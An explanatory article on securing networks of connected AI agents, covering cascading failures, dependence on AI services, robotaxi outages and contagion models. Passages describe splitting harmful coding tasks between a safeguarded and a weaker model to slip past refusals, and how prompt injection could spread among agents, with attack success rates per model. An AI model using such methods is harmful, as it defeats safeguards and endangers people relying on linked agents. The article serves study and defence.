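# Securing networks of AI systems that daily life depends on

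## Connected AI systems and what it means to secure them

Multi-agent security is the study of how to protect AI systems that exchange messages, share data or depend on the same services. It covers problems that pass between them, such as a false message that several systems act on in turn. The name dates from 2023, and the field draws on computer security, AI safety research and the older study of how failures and diseases spread through networks. The field now matters outside laboratories because AI systems handle documents, bookings and customer queries, and a fault in one can affect people who have never used it.

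### What an AI agent is

Most of these systems run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text in reply to text. A simple chatbot only produces text, while an AI agent also acts through software tools, for example by sending an e-mail, changing a calendar entry or paying a bill. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the difference as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. An agent asked to find a patient an appointment might search the diary, find the week full, try the next week and then send the patient two possible times, all from a single instruction.

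The model plans in this loop, and ordinary software around it, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back in. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it, so agents vary in how autonomous they are. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, from security agencies in five countries, uses a stricter description, in which agentic systems decide and act "without human intervention". Many working agents don't meet that description because they need a person's approval, but they can still pass on an error that the approver misses. Reid and colleagues list weaknesses that make such errors likely: LLMs fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes of wording and often misstate how confident they are.

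### Four kinds of link

An AI network is a set of AI systems linked by messages, shared data, shared tools or shared suppliers. At a hypothetical clinic, for example, a booking agent arranges appointments by exchanging messages with the agents of a pharmacy, an insurer, a laboratory, a transport firm and a bank, and with an assistant on the patient's phone. Each of these seven agents has a different owner. Together they form an AI network, although nobody designed them as one system and nobody at the clinic could map all of it.

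The simplest link between AI systems is a message. The booking agent sends the insurer's agent a question about whether a policy covers a visit, and the insurer's agent replies. Older software also exchanges messages, but through forms with fixed fields. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) points out that modern agents, by contrast, often communicate in free-form language. A date field rejects "the Tuesday after the holiday", whereas a language model accepts it and picks a date. This is convenient, but the model can pick the wrong date without triggering an error message.

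Agents can also affect one another through shared data or memory, without exchanging messages. For example, the laboratory's agent writes a result into a patient's record, and days later the pharmacy's agent reads the record and adjusts a dose. A mistake in shared data or memory can remain there for weeks before anything acts on it.

A shared tool is a program that several agents use. If the booking agent and the transport firm's agent both look up addresses in the same online directory, one bad entry gives both the same wrong street, so comparing their answers will not reveal the error.

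The remaining link is a shared supplier. The clinic, the insurer and the laboratory may all rent the same model from one company, or run their agents in the same data centre. Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, which would exclude a shared supplier because nothing passes between the agents. It belongs on the list because patients are affected when the supplier fails and agents that have never been in contact stop working, or make the same error, at the same time.

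Two open standards have made AI systems easier to connect. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a common way to connect AI systems to data sources, so that developers don't have to build a separate connection for each one. In the version released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request carries its own identifying details and any copy of a server can answer it. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes a "card" stating what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and hand over tasks. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), A2A connects agents across organisations, while MCP connects an agent to its tools and data.

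The extent of daily use is less clear than the announcements suggest. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, describes a Huawei phone assistant that hands long tasks to agents inside apps, and an integration that lets assistants start WeChat calls. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. More often, agents working for different members of staff came into contact through a shared document, calendar or codebase. Both accounts may well be right, since a standard's host naturally highlights its most advanced users. But the invented clinic is somewhat ahead of ordinary practice, at least in how many firms it connects.

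### One wrong date

Suppose in April the clinic books a patient for a minor procedure on 5 June. The booking agent requests the insurer's approval and writes the date as 06/05, month first. The insurer's agent reads it day first and approves a visit on 6 May. Its reply spells the date out in words, which removes the only sign that the date was ambiguous.

The clinic has instructed its booking agent to use the date on the approval, because the insurer will pay only for that day. The booking agent therefore sends 6 May to the other agents. The laboratory's agent reserves a blood test for 4 May. The patient has to stop her blood-thinning tablets five days before the procedure, so the pharmacy's agent leaves them out of her pack from 1 May. The transport firm's agent reserves a car. The booking agent asks the bank's agent for the patient's share of the cost, payable on the day of the visit, and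 the bank's agent checks the request with the assistant on her phone. The assistant finds the same date in her calendar and approves. The calendar entry came from the booking agent, so this check only looks like independent confirmation.

The clinic's diary still shows 5 June, so its staff see nothing wrong. The patient arrives on 6 May, after five days without the medicine that protects her from clots, and the clinic is not expecting her. She took the last car free that morning, so a man across town who has never dealt with the clinic missed his hospital visit. Before June, the patient will need a new approval and another blood test, and she will have to pause her tablets again.

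The reach of a failure is the set of systems and people it can affect. Here it includes all seven agents, the patient and a stranger. After the first misreading, no agent made a mistake of its own; each did what its owner had set it up to do with the date it received. A clinic working by telephone and fax could have made the same mistake, but more people would have been involved, and one of them might have wondered why a procedure in June needed a blood test in early May. Reid and colleagues list speed as one of the real differences between agents and staff, since a failure can spread through a chain of agents before a person has time to step in.

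### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists commonly classify harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only the people entitled to some information can read it, so a medical letter left on a shared office printer is no longer confidential. Integrity means that information stays correct and that nobody changes it without the right to, so a pharmacist sees the same dose the doctor wrote. Availability means that a service works when people need it, such as a cash machine on a Saturday night. Securing an AI network means preserving all three properties for everyone the network affects, even while part of it is failing or under attack.

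Harm can change type as it spreads through a network. The wrong date began as a loss of integrity in one message and ended as a loss of availability for the patient and for the man who needed the car. Unlike a wrong date, a loss of confidentiality cannot be corrected afterwards. The transport firm's agent needs only an address and a time, but if the booking agent sends it the whole appointment record, the firm also learns the reason for the visit.

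The episode was an accident because nobody meant the date to be wrong. If someone had forged the insurer's reply to free a slot in June, the same words would have been an attack, and the other agents would have handled them in the same way. It makes sense to study attacks and accidents together because they spread through the same connections, and a barrier that stops one will often stop the other.

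Accidents and attacks call for different prevention, because an attacker can search for the weakest point and try again after a failure. A rule that every date must name its month would have stopped the misreading, but a forger would comply with it. Signed agent cards, introduced in the first stable version of A2A, let an agent verify the identity of the agent it is dealing with. This helps against an impostor but does not prevent an honest error by the insurer's real agent.

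*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between safety, which aims to prevent harm from a system, and security, which aims to prevent harm to it. The two are hard to separate in a network, because harm to the insurer's agent spreads to others as soon as the agent sends its reply.

### Cascades and common causes

The spread of the wrong date was a cascade, a sequence in which one failure causes another, and so on. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, included cascades among its ten main risks for AI agents. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) summarises the entry as a single error or false signal that passes through connected agents and does more damage as it goes.

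In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they depend on the same thing, and none of them makes the others fail. If a clinic, an insurer and a laboratory rent the same model and its provider goes down, all three of their agents stop at once. Systems can also share errors in this way. Reid and colleagues observe that many copies of an agent can run from a single specification, so one flaw appears identically in every copy, which has no parallel among employees who think for themselves.

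Cascades and common-cause failures need different remedies. Blocking the insurer's reply would have stopped the cascade, but blocking messages between the agents doesn't help when a provider has an outage. Only a second provider, or a staff member using the telephone, can keep the appointments going. A common-cause failure can also set off a cascade. While the insurer's agent is down, unanswered requests pile up at the booking agent until it slows for everybody, including patients whose insurers don't use the provider.

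### Where the field came from

In 2023, Schroeder de Witt, Milani and colleagues organised the workshop *Multi-Agent Security: Security as Key to AI Safety* at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They wrote in the announcement that researchers in cyber security, AI capabilities, safety and policy had few places to share what they knew. Hammond (2023) gave a keynote at the workshop, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which outlined a report then in preparation.

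"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways in which groups of agents fail: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents that should compete, such as sellers in a market, cooperate instead. It also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, including multi-agent security.

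Schroeder de Witt's paper, also from 2025, treats multi-agent security as a field in its own right and defines it as "the study of security challenges in multi-agent systems", meaning networks of two or more autonomous agents that affect one another directly or by changing their shared environment. The definition covers threats that arise or grow when agents interact, and ways to prevent, detect and govern them. It also includes the performance and coordination lost to protection, the design of safer ways for agents to interact, and the points where agents interact with people and institutions.

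The definition rests on the claim that securing every agent separately does not secure the network. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues that offers limited support for this claim. The experiment split harmful programming tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. Working alone, the models produced the intended vulnerable code in under 3% of attempts, but one pairing produced it in 43%. Each request to the capable model looked harmless, so it did not trigger the model's safeguards. The models are now old and were tested in a laboratory, but the argument does not depend on their age or the setting.

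Researchers disagree about how much of the field is new. Schroeder de Witt considers its problems fundamentally different from those that existing security methods address. Reid and colleagues are more reserved. They regard many multi-agent failures as single-agent failures that have spread, and they see close parallels with how organisations already manage fallible staff, by limiting permissions, separating duties, keeping records and vetting suppliers. The clinic's wrong date, an old kind of error in a faster system, fits their view rather well.

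The definition also doesn't fully cover some failures that matter in practice. The forged approval clearly fits. The honest misreading fits less well, because nobody posed a threat, and an outage at a shared provider hardly fits at all, because the agents never interacted. Any of the three can leave a patient without her tablets, so a clinic that protected itself only against the forgery would still be exposed to the other two.

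## Why the same failure does more harm as reliance grows

Suppose the insurer from the clinic example loses its AI provider for an afternoon this year and again three years from now. This year, two clerks still know how to approve a visit by telephone, so the outage is a nuisance. Three years later, the clerks have moved to other jobs and ten times as many clinics send their requests to the agent. The second outage lasts no longer than the first, but far more patients go without approvals because more people rely on the service and fewer of them have a fallback. A fallback is another way to get the service when the usual AI system is down or nobody trusts its output.

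### A simple product

A rough estimate of the harm multiplies five quantities:

harm per year = failures per year × people affected × hours per failure × share without a fallback × harm per person-hour

If a service with 1 million users fails twice a year for three hours each time, and 10% of its users have no fallback, those users lose 2 × 1,000,000 × 3 × 0.1 = 600,000 person-hours a year. If the service grows to 10 million users and half of them have no fallback, the loss rises to 30 million person-hours a year. This is fifty times as much, with a factor of ten from the extra users and a factor of five from the larger share of users without a fallback. The service is as reliable as before, since it is still down for six hours a year and works more than 99.9% of the time.

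To get back to 600,000 person-hours through reliability alone, the operator would have to cut its failures from two a year to one every 25 years, or end each one in under four minutes. An operator that halved its failures every year would need almost six years to reach that rate.

The last quantity is the harm done per lost hour, which varies enormously. Losing a recipe chatbot for an hour barely affects its user, but an hour without the software that routes ambulances can lead to a death. The harm per hour may also rise gradually, since people who have come to trust a tool tend to give it more serious work.

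The product works best for measuring the harm from a system being unavailable. When a system gives wrong answers instead, the hours include all the time before somebody notices, so the clinic's wrong date did damage for weeks even though every agent was working. A leak of medical records is permanent, so its harm can't be measured by counting hours.

### What the product leaves out

Multiplying the five quantities treats them as independent, but some of them increase others. Attackers prefer large targets because one working method gives them access to more people, so failures per year can rise with the number of users. If attacks rose in proportion to users, ten times the users would mean a hundred times the harm from attacks, even if fallbacks stayed the same. The real increase is probably smaller, since a larger operator can also afford better defences.

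Services also depend on one another, which makes it hard to count the people a failure affects. The man who missed his hospital visit in the clinic example did not use any of the services himself. When one service supplies others, the count must include their customers, but the supplier has no list of them.

Fallbacks can also be overwhelmed. A telephone line with five staff can serve fifty stranded patients but not five thousand, so the share of people without a fallback can depend on the size of the failure. A yearly total of person-hours doesn't show when those hours occur, which matters because a city copes more easily with a thousand stalled cars spread over a year than with a thousand on one evening.

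### Use and dependence

The best-known adoption figures measure use. OpenAI counts the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and the consultancy McKinsey asks companies whether they are trying out AI agents or already scaling them up. A translator who checks one phrase a week and one who can no longer meet a deadline without the tool both count as users. Growth in such figures is good evidence that the second quantity in the product is rising, but little evidence about the fourth.

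The same gap appears with robotaxis, or self-driving taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had more than 2,500 vehicles at the start of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A later article on the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives figures of over 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities and about 500,000 paid rides a week. Most of those riders could presumably have taken a bus or an ordinary taxi, so the number of rides doesn't show how much people depend on the service. Measuring dependence requires taking the AI away and observing what happens.

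### Four weeks without ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, a four-week ban in Italy cut off every ChatGPT user in the country at once. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, treated the ban as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that affects one group but not similar ones. They followed 88,022 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, France and Portugal, from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. They subtracted the change in France and Portugal from the change in Italy to cancel out any seasonal lull common to all three countries.

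Programmers' output in Italy fell by 6.4%, counting new projects, saved changes to code and changes proposed to other people's projects. The drop was concentrated among less experienced programmers. Uptake of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

The 6.4% loss is an average over all the Italian programmers in the data, including any who never used ChatGPT. If a third of them used it, the loss among users would be about 19%. Most of the work still continued, which suggests that a user with no replacement for the tool can lose much less than an hour of work for each hour without it.

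Kreitmeir and Raschky examined the same ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) and found a sizable drop in output that soon faded. They also tracked the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, and concluded that Italians had found ways around the block. According to Bonabi and colleagues, a later version of the work compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it and found no significant overall effect. In that version, less experienced programmers did more and better work without ChatGPT.

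The two teams contradict each other about beginners. This may be partly because they studied different lengths of time. A few days cover the rush to find a replacement, while a month also covers slower work such as finishing a project. Bonabi and colleagues argue from separate checks that workarounds barely affected their result. Neither team could observe deep dependence, because ChatGPT was about four months old when the ban began and few people had yet rebuilt their jobs around it. A ban of the same length would probably do more harm now.

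A smaller experiment suggests that reliance can also reduce the variety of people's ideas. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) assigned 61 university students to do creative tasks for seven days, either alone or with ChatGPT, and surveyed them again a month later. Students who had used ChatGPT lost their gain in creativity once they stopped using it, but their ideas remained more alike. The evidence is suggestive at most because the sample was small and the exposure short.

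### Doctors on the days without AI

A fallback is often a person who can still do the work, so a loss of skill would raise the share without a fallback even if nobody lost their job. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates develop fewer cancers later.

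*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was switched on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the tool.

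The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its true size is uncertain. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to a prompt become less attentive without one.

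Other explanations are possible. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with and without AI, so doctors may have been busier. The extra patients came from the waiting list, because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and they may have differed from earlier patients. The steepest falls came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so there is no sign in the study that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which found no other direct evidence of lost skill,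 treats the result as an early signal.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% at the start, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for the mix of patients, that final rate did not differ significantly from the starting one.

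The Polish researchers tested doctors' unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors were tested after the tool had been permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also gained two years of practice during the study, which could conceal a modest loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

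The Polish situation is more relevant to outages, and if anything it is milder than a real one. An outage is unscheduled and affects people who used the tool yesterday and expect it back tomorrow. If the loss of skill is real but fades within weeks of the tool's removal, it would be greatest during the kind of short failure that a fallback is supposed to cover.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

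On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) puts the start at about 1:09 p.m. Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo had about 1,000 vehicles, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sent so many requests at once that the answers came late and some cars stood waiting in traffic.

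CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that Waymo told a city hearing in March that about 70 dispatchers were on duty at any time for its entire fleet. Suppose, generously, that all 70 serve San Francisco's 1,000 cars and spend one minute on each request. If each car asks for help once in every 100 minutes of driving, about ten requests arrive per minute and most dispatchers sit idle. If each car asks once in every ten minutes of driving, a fully moving fleet sends 100 requests per minute, but the dispatchers can answer only 70. The queue then grows until only 700 cars are moving and the other 300 are waiting, each for about four minutes at a time. The request rates and the one-minute answers are invented, but many other numbers would produce the same jump from idle staff to hundreds of stationary cars.

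This calculation understates the problem on real streets, where a waiting car gets in the way of others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam means releasing certain cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff treat each car as a separate case. CBS News and Axios both reported that the mobile network also failed in places, so some cars lost contact with the staff altogether. Waymo's December account mentions only the backlog, but the two explanations could both be true.

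Nobody outside Waymo knows how many of its cars stalled. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer declined to give the number at a hearing in January, calling it a "trade secret". The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is more than Waymo is thought to have had in the city. GSMinfo reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, so the authority's figure probably counts stops, with some cars stopping more than once.

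The effects on other people are better documented. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In at least 63 instances, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Calls to 911 rose by 40%, GSMinfo reports, and the city's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. The service stopped only after the mayor had contacted one of Waymo's chief executives. The company announced the suspension shortly after 7 p.m., according to Mission Local (2025), about six hours after the blackout began, and its cars returned on Sunday afternoon.

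Waymo says the dark traffic lights were the main cause of the gridlock. It may be right, but at the March hearing it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gridlock they caused. Human drivers also hesitate at dark junctions, but Waymo's cars wait for an answer from the same 70 people.

Experts drew opposite lessons. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued to CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without any connection, and that regulators had caused the trouble by requiring one. Waymo's fix is closer to Riggs's view. It now gives its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively.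 That removes one cause of sudden demand for remote help, but an earthquake would produce others.

The product for Waymo's customers that evening is modest, because a stranded rider can usually get out and walk. That figure would leave out the patient in the delayed ambulance, who may never have ridden in a robotaxi and had no fallback for a blocked street.

### Robotaxi failures in 2026

A blackout triggered the San Francisco stoppage, but police attributed one in the Chinese city of Wuhan to a "system malfunction". More than 100 robotaxis belonging to the internet company Baidu stopped there one evening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Baidu had only hundreds of cars in the city, so a substantial part of its fleet failed at once. A screen in one car displayed a message that staff would arrive within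 five minutes, but nobody came. That passenger got out without help, but others were afraid to open the door because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries.

San Francisco had more trouble on 4 July, when traffic, crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars. Some stood still so long that their batteries ran out and tow trucks had to remove them, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, so this is weaker evidence of a fault in the cars. The incident still led Mayor Daniel Lurie to ask California for standards on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*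 (2026).

In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A regulator worried about one human driver can suspend that driver's licence, but when every car runs the same software, concern about a few cars can lead the regulator to take the whole fleet off the road. People who depend on the service then lose it even if no car has broken down.

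### The case for calm

For chatbots as most people use them now, outages seem to matter less than this arithmetic suggests. Most are short, and many users can switch to a rival. When several large AI services went down at about the same time on 3 September 2026, the main disruptions lasted from roughly half an hour at OpenAI to three and a half hours at Grok, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Even the longer Claude outage in June that IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* recalls was over in about seven hours. Much of the work that stops can wait until the afternoon, so the arithmetic overstates the loss by counting postponed hours as lost ones. The small effect of Italy's much longer ban supports this view. It is less true of services that cannot wait. The ambulance in San Francisco lost 40 minutes, which would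 hardly register as an outage on a provider's status page.

Software without AI can cause the same problem. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and AI was not the cause. AI can make such a failure more harmful when it replaces the people who could take over. A clerk whose computer crashes still knows how to approve a visit, but an insurer that has replaced the clerk with an AI agent may have nobody who does. An organisation that keeps the clerk is no more exposed than it was with older software.

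The strongest objection is that AI also helps patients on the days when it works. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of examinations with AI and 46.6% without it. Given that gain of 12.5 points and the Polish loss of six points on unaided days, AI would have to be unavailable on more than two-thirds of days before patients were worse off overall. However, this calculation combines results from two countries, and it may overstate the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues note that if exposure to AI weakens doctors' unaided work, the comparison group in a trial like the Danish one may already perform worse than it did before AI arrived, which would make the gain look too large. In their own four centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with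 28.4% before it was introduced, although chance could explain that difference.

Average safety figures for robotaxis can also hide rare failures. According to SlashGear, Waymo's own data show that its cars have fewer serious injury crashes than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities. The San Francisco mayor's office now believes, GSMinfo reports, that the cars do well in ordinary conditions and fail in unusual ones. A fleet could prevent injuries all year and still make one emergency worse, for example if a parked car delayed an ambulance. A comparison of crashes would not count that harm because the car did not crash.

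## Models of how one failure sets off others

The number of people a failure affects depends on how far it spreads from the system where it began. Epidemiologists, physicists and economists modelled this kind of spread in diseases, power grids and banks long before AI agents existed, and four of their models apply reasonably well to networks of AI systems. The models differ in what makes the next system fail: contact with one failed system, the failure of several neighbours, a sudden extra load, or the loss of something it depends on. Operators need to know which cause applies, because adding links between systems speeds up some kinds of spread and stops others.

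### Spread by contact

A branching model treats a fault like an infection. Each failed system has a number of contacts, and each contact has some chance of catching the fault and passing it on. Multiplying the two gives the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of further systems that one failed system brings down:

R = contacts × chance of passing the fault on

Suppose an agent sends a corrupted file to six others, and each has a 10% chance of taking in the error and repeating it in files of its own. R is then 0.6. The first agent brings down 0.6 others on average, those bring down 0.36 more, and the next round adds 0.216. The sum 1 + R + R² + … comes to 1/(1−R) whenever R is below 1, so the expected total is 2.5 systems, including the first. Modest changes in the chance have a large effect on that total:

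| Chance per contact | R | Expected total of failed systems | Chance that the spread never dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1.2 | no limit | about 37% |

The totals are averages, and few real cascades would match them. At R = 0.9, 38% of faults never spread beyond the first system, so the average reaches ten only because a few faults spread very widely. At R = 1.2, nearly two-thirds of faults still die out by chance, so a network where two or three faults have died out may still be above the threshold. "No limit" also assumes an endless supply of healthy systems. In a real network, R falls as the fault spreads, and an R of 1.2 drops to 1 once one in six contacts has failed or is protected.

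The clinic's wrong date spread this way. At most steps, the chance that an agent would pass it on was close to 100%, because the agents trusted the date they received. It stopped spreading when it reached agents that had nobody left to send it to.

A few well-connected agents can make a fault spread much faster than the average number of contacts suggests. Suppose nine in ten agents have two contacts each and one in ten has 42. The average is still six, but 70% of link ends belong to the well-connected agents, so a fault that follows a link at random will usually reach one of them. A newly infected agent then has about 29 further contacts on average. If the fault has a 10% chance of spreading to each contact, R is about 2.9, compared with 0.6 in the network where every agent has six contacts.

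*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses a branching model to estimate when one compromised agent can start an outbreak among others. For the chance that a message compromises an agent that reads it, the paper uses published success rates of prompt injection, an attack that places text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. In the benchmark, 10.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model. At that rate, if ten agents read each message, R, the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise, is just above 1, and a single compromised agent has a 14% chance of starting an outbreak that never dies out. With twenty readers, the chance is 85%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, against which 29.6% of attacks succeeded, four readers are enough to raise R above 1.

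Whether a failure spreads depends only on the chance that a message fools an agent multiplied by the number of agents it reaches, so making a model ten times harder to fool does not help if each message also reaches ten times as many agents. On a forum where every agent reads every post, eleven agents would be enough to put even the most resistant of these models above the threshold.

Wang and Saxena treat their rates as upper reference points, since an agent may obey a planted instruction without passing it on. But attackers who adapt their text succeed much more often than the benchmark suggests. The paper cites results in which such attacks succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4. At that rate, two readers per agent are enough for an attack to keep spreading. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exact thresholds will go out of date sooner than the trade-off between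 resistance and number of readers.

### Two kinds of agent, each apparently safe

A single R averages over systems that behave very differently. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, replaces it with a matrix, a table that has one row for each kind of agent spreading the fault and one column for each kind catching it. His example has networked agents, which write messages and shared files, and more isolated agents, which use some of those files. All the numbers are invented:

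| One compromised agent of this kind | New networked agents compromised | New isolated agents compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A networked agent passes the fault to an average of 0.75 other networked agents, and an isolated agent to 0.45 other isolated agents. Both figures are below 1, so neither kind can sustain an outbreak alone, but the two together can. One networked agent starts a chain that compromises 1/(1−0.75) = 4 networked agents, including itself. Those four pass the fault to 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents. Further spread among isolated agents raises that to about 2.9, and these pass the fault back to 2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 networked agents. Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies the number of compromised networked agents by 1.6.

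A trip takes several rounds of infection, so growth per round is slower. The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of newly compromised agents multiplies each round once the mix of the two kinds has settled. It is 1.092 here, and with only one kind it would equal R. Early spread tends to grow when the spectral radius is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1.

For two kinds of agent there is a shortcut. Call the two within-kind numbers a and d, and the two crossing numbers b and c. If a and d are both below 1, the loop sustains itself exactly when

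b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

In the example, 0.220 is greater than 0.1375. Matsuoka then supposes that the operators isolate messages, quarantine imported files and remove compromised agents faster. This lowers all four numbers and reduces the spectral radius to 0.381. One compromised networked agent would then lead to about 1.7 compromised agents in total, including itself.

Adding up the rows makes the result look less paradoxical. A networked agent compromises 1.15 others on average, counting both kinds, so anyone who could see the whole table would notice the danger. But the two kinds may well have different owners. A clinic and an insurer that each counted infections only among their own agents could both correctly report a number below 1.

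### When one bad neighbour is not enough

Some systems can withstand one faulty contact. For example, a pharmacy's agent might change a dose only if at least a quarter of the records it consults show the new figure. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) models this behaviour in networks where each node (a person, firm or machine) switches state when the share of its neighbours that have switched reaches a threshold.

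With a threshold of 25%, an agent that consults four records will change the dose if one of them is wrong. An agent that consults five needs two wrong records, because one in five is 20%. According to *Local cascades induced global contagion*, Watts called a node "vulnerable" if one switched neighbour is enough to tip it, and "stable" if it needs more. A small failure travels far when vulnerable nodes connect to one another in a large cluster.

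Adding links therefore helps cascades at first and then hinders them. With fewer than about one link per node, the network is in fragments and cascades cannot travel far. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) describes how, as links increase, the clusters of vulnerable nodes grow until one makes up most of the network. With still more links, cascades stop again because nodes with many ties to stable neighbours are hard to flip, as Whitney explains in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*.

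The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares this with infection. In networks where nodes have similar numbers of links, both have a tipping point at 1 divided by the average number of links. With four links per node, an infection spreads widely if its chance of passing along a link is above 25%, whereas a threshold cascade can spread widely if the threshold is below 25%. Doubling the links to eight lowers both tipping points to 12.5%, so infections spread more easily and threshold cascades less easily.

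Checking more sources before acting should therefore help an agent if those sources make their mistakes independently. But if four of ten records copy the same faulty entry, that one error counts four times, and a threshold of 25% gives no protection. Mixing cautious and careless agents also widens the range of conditions in which large cascades occur, because their thresholds vary.

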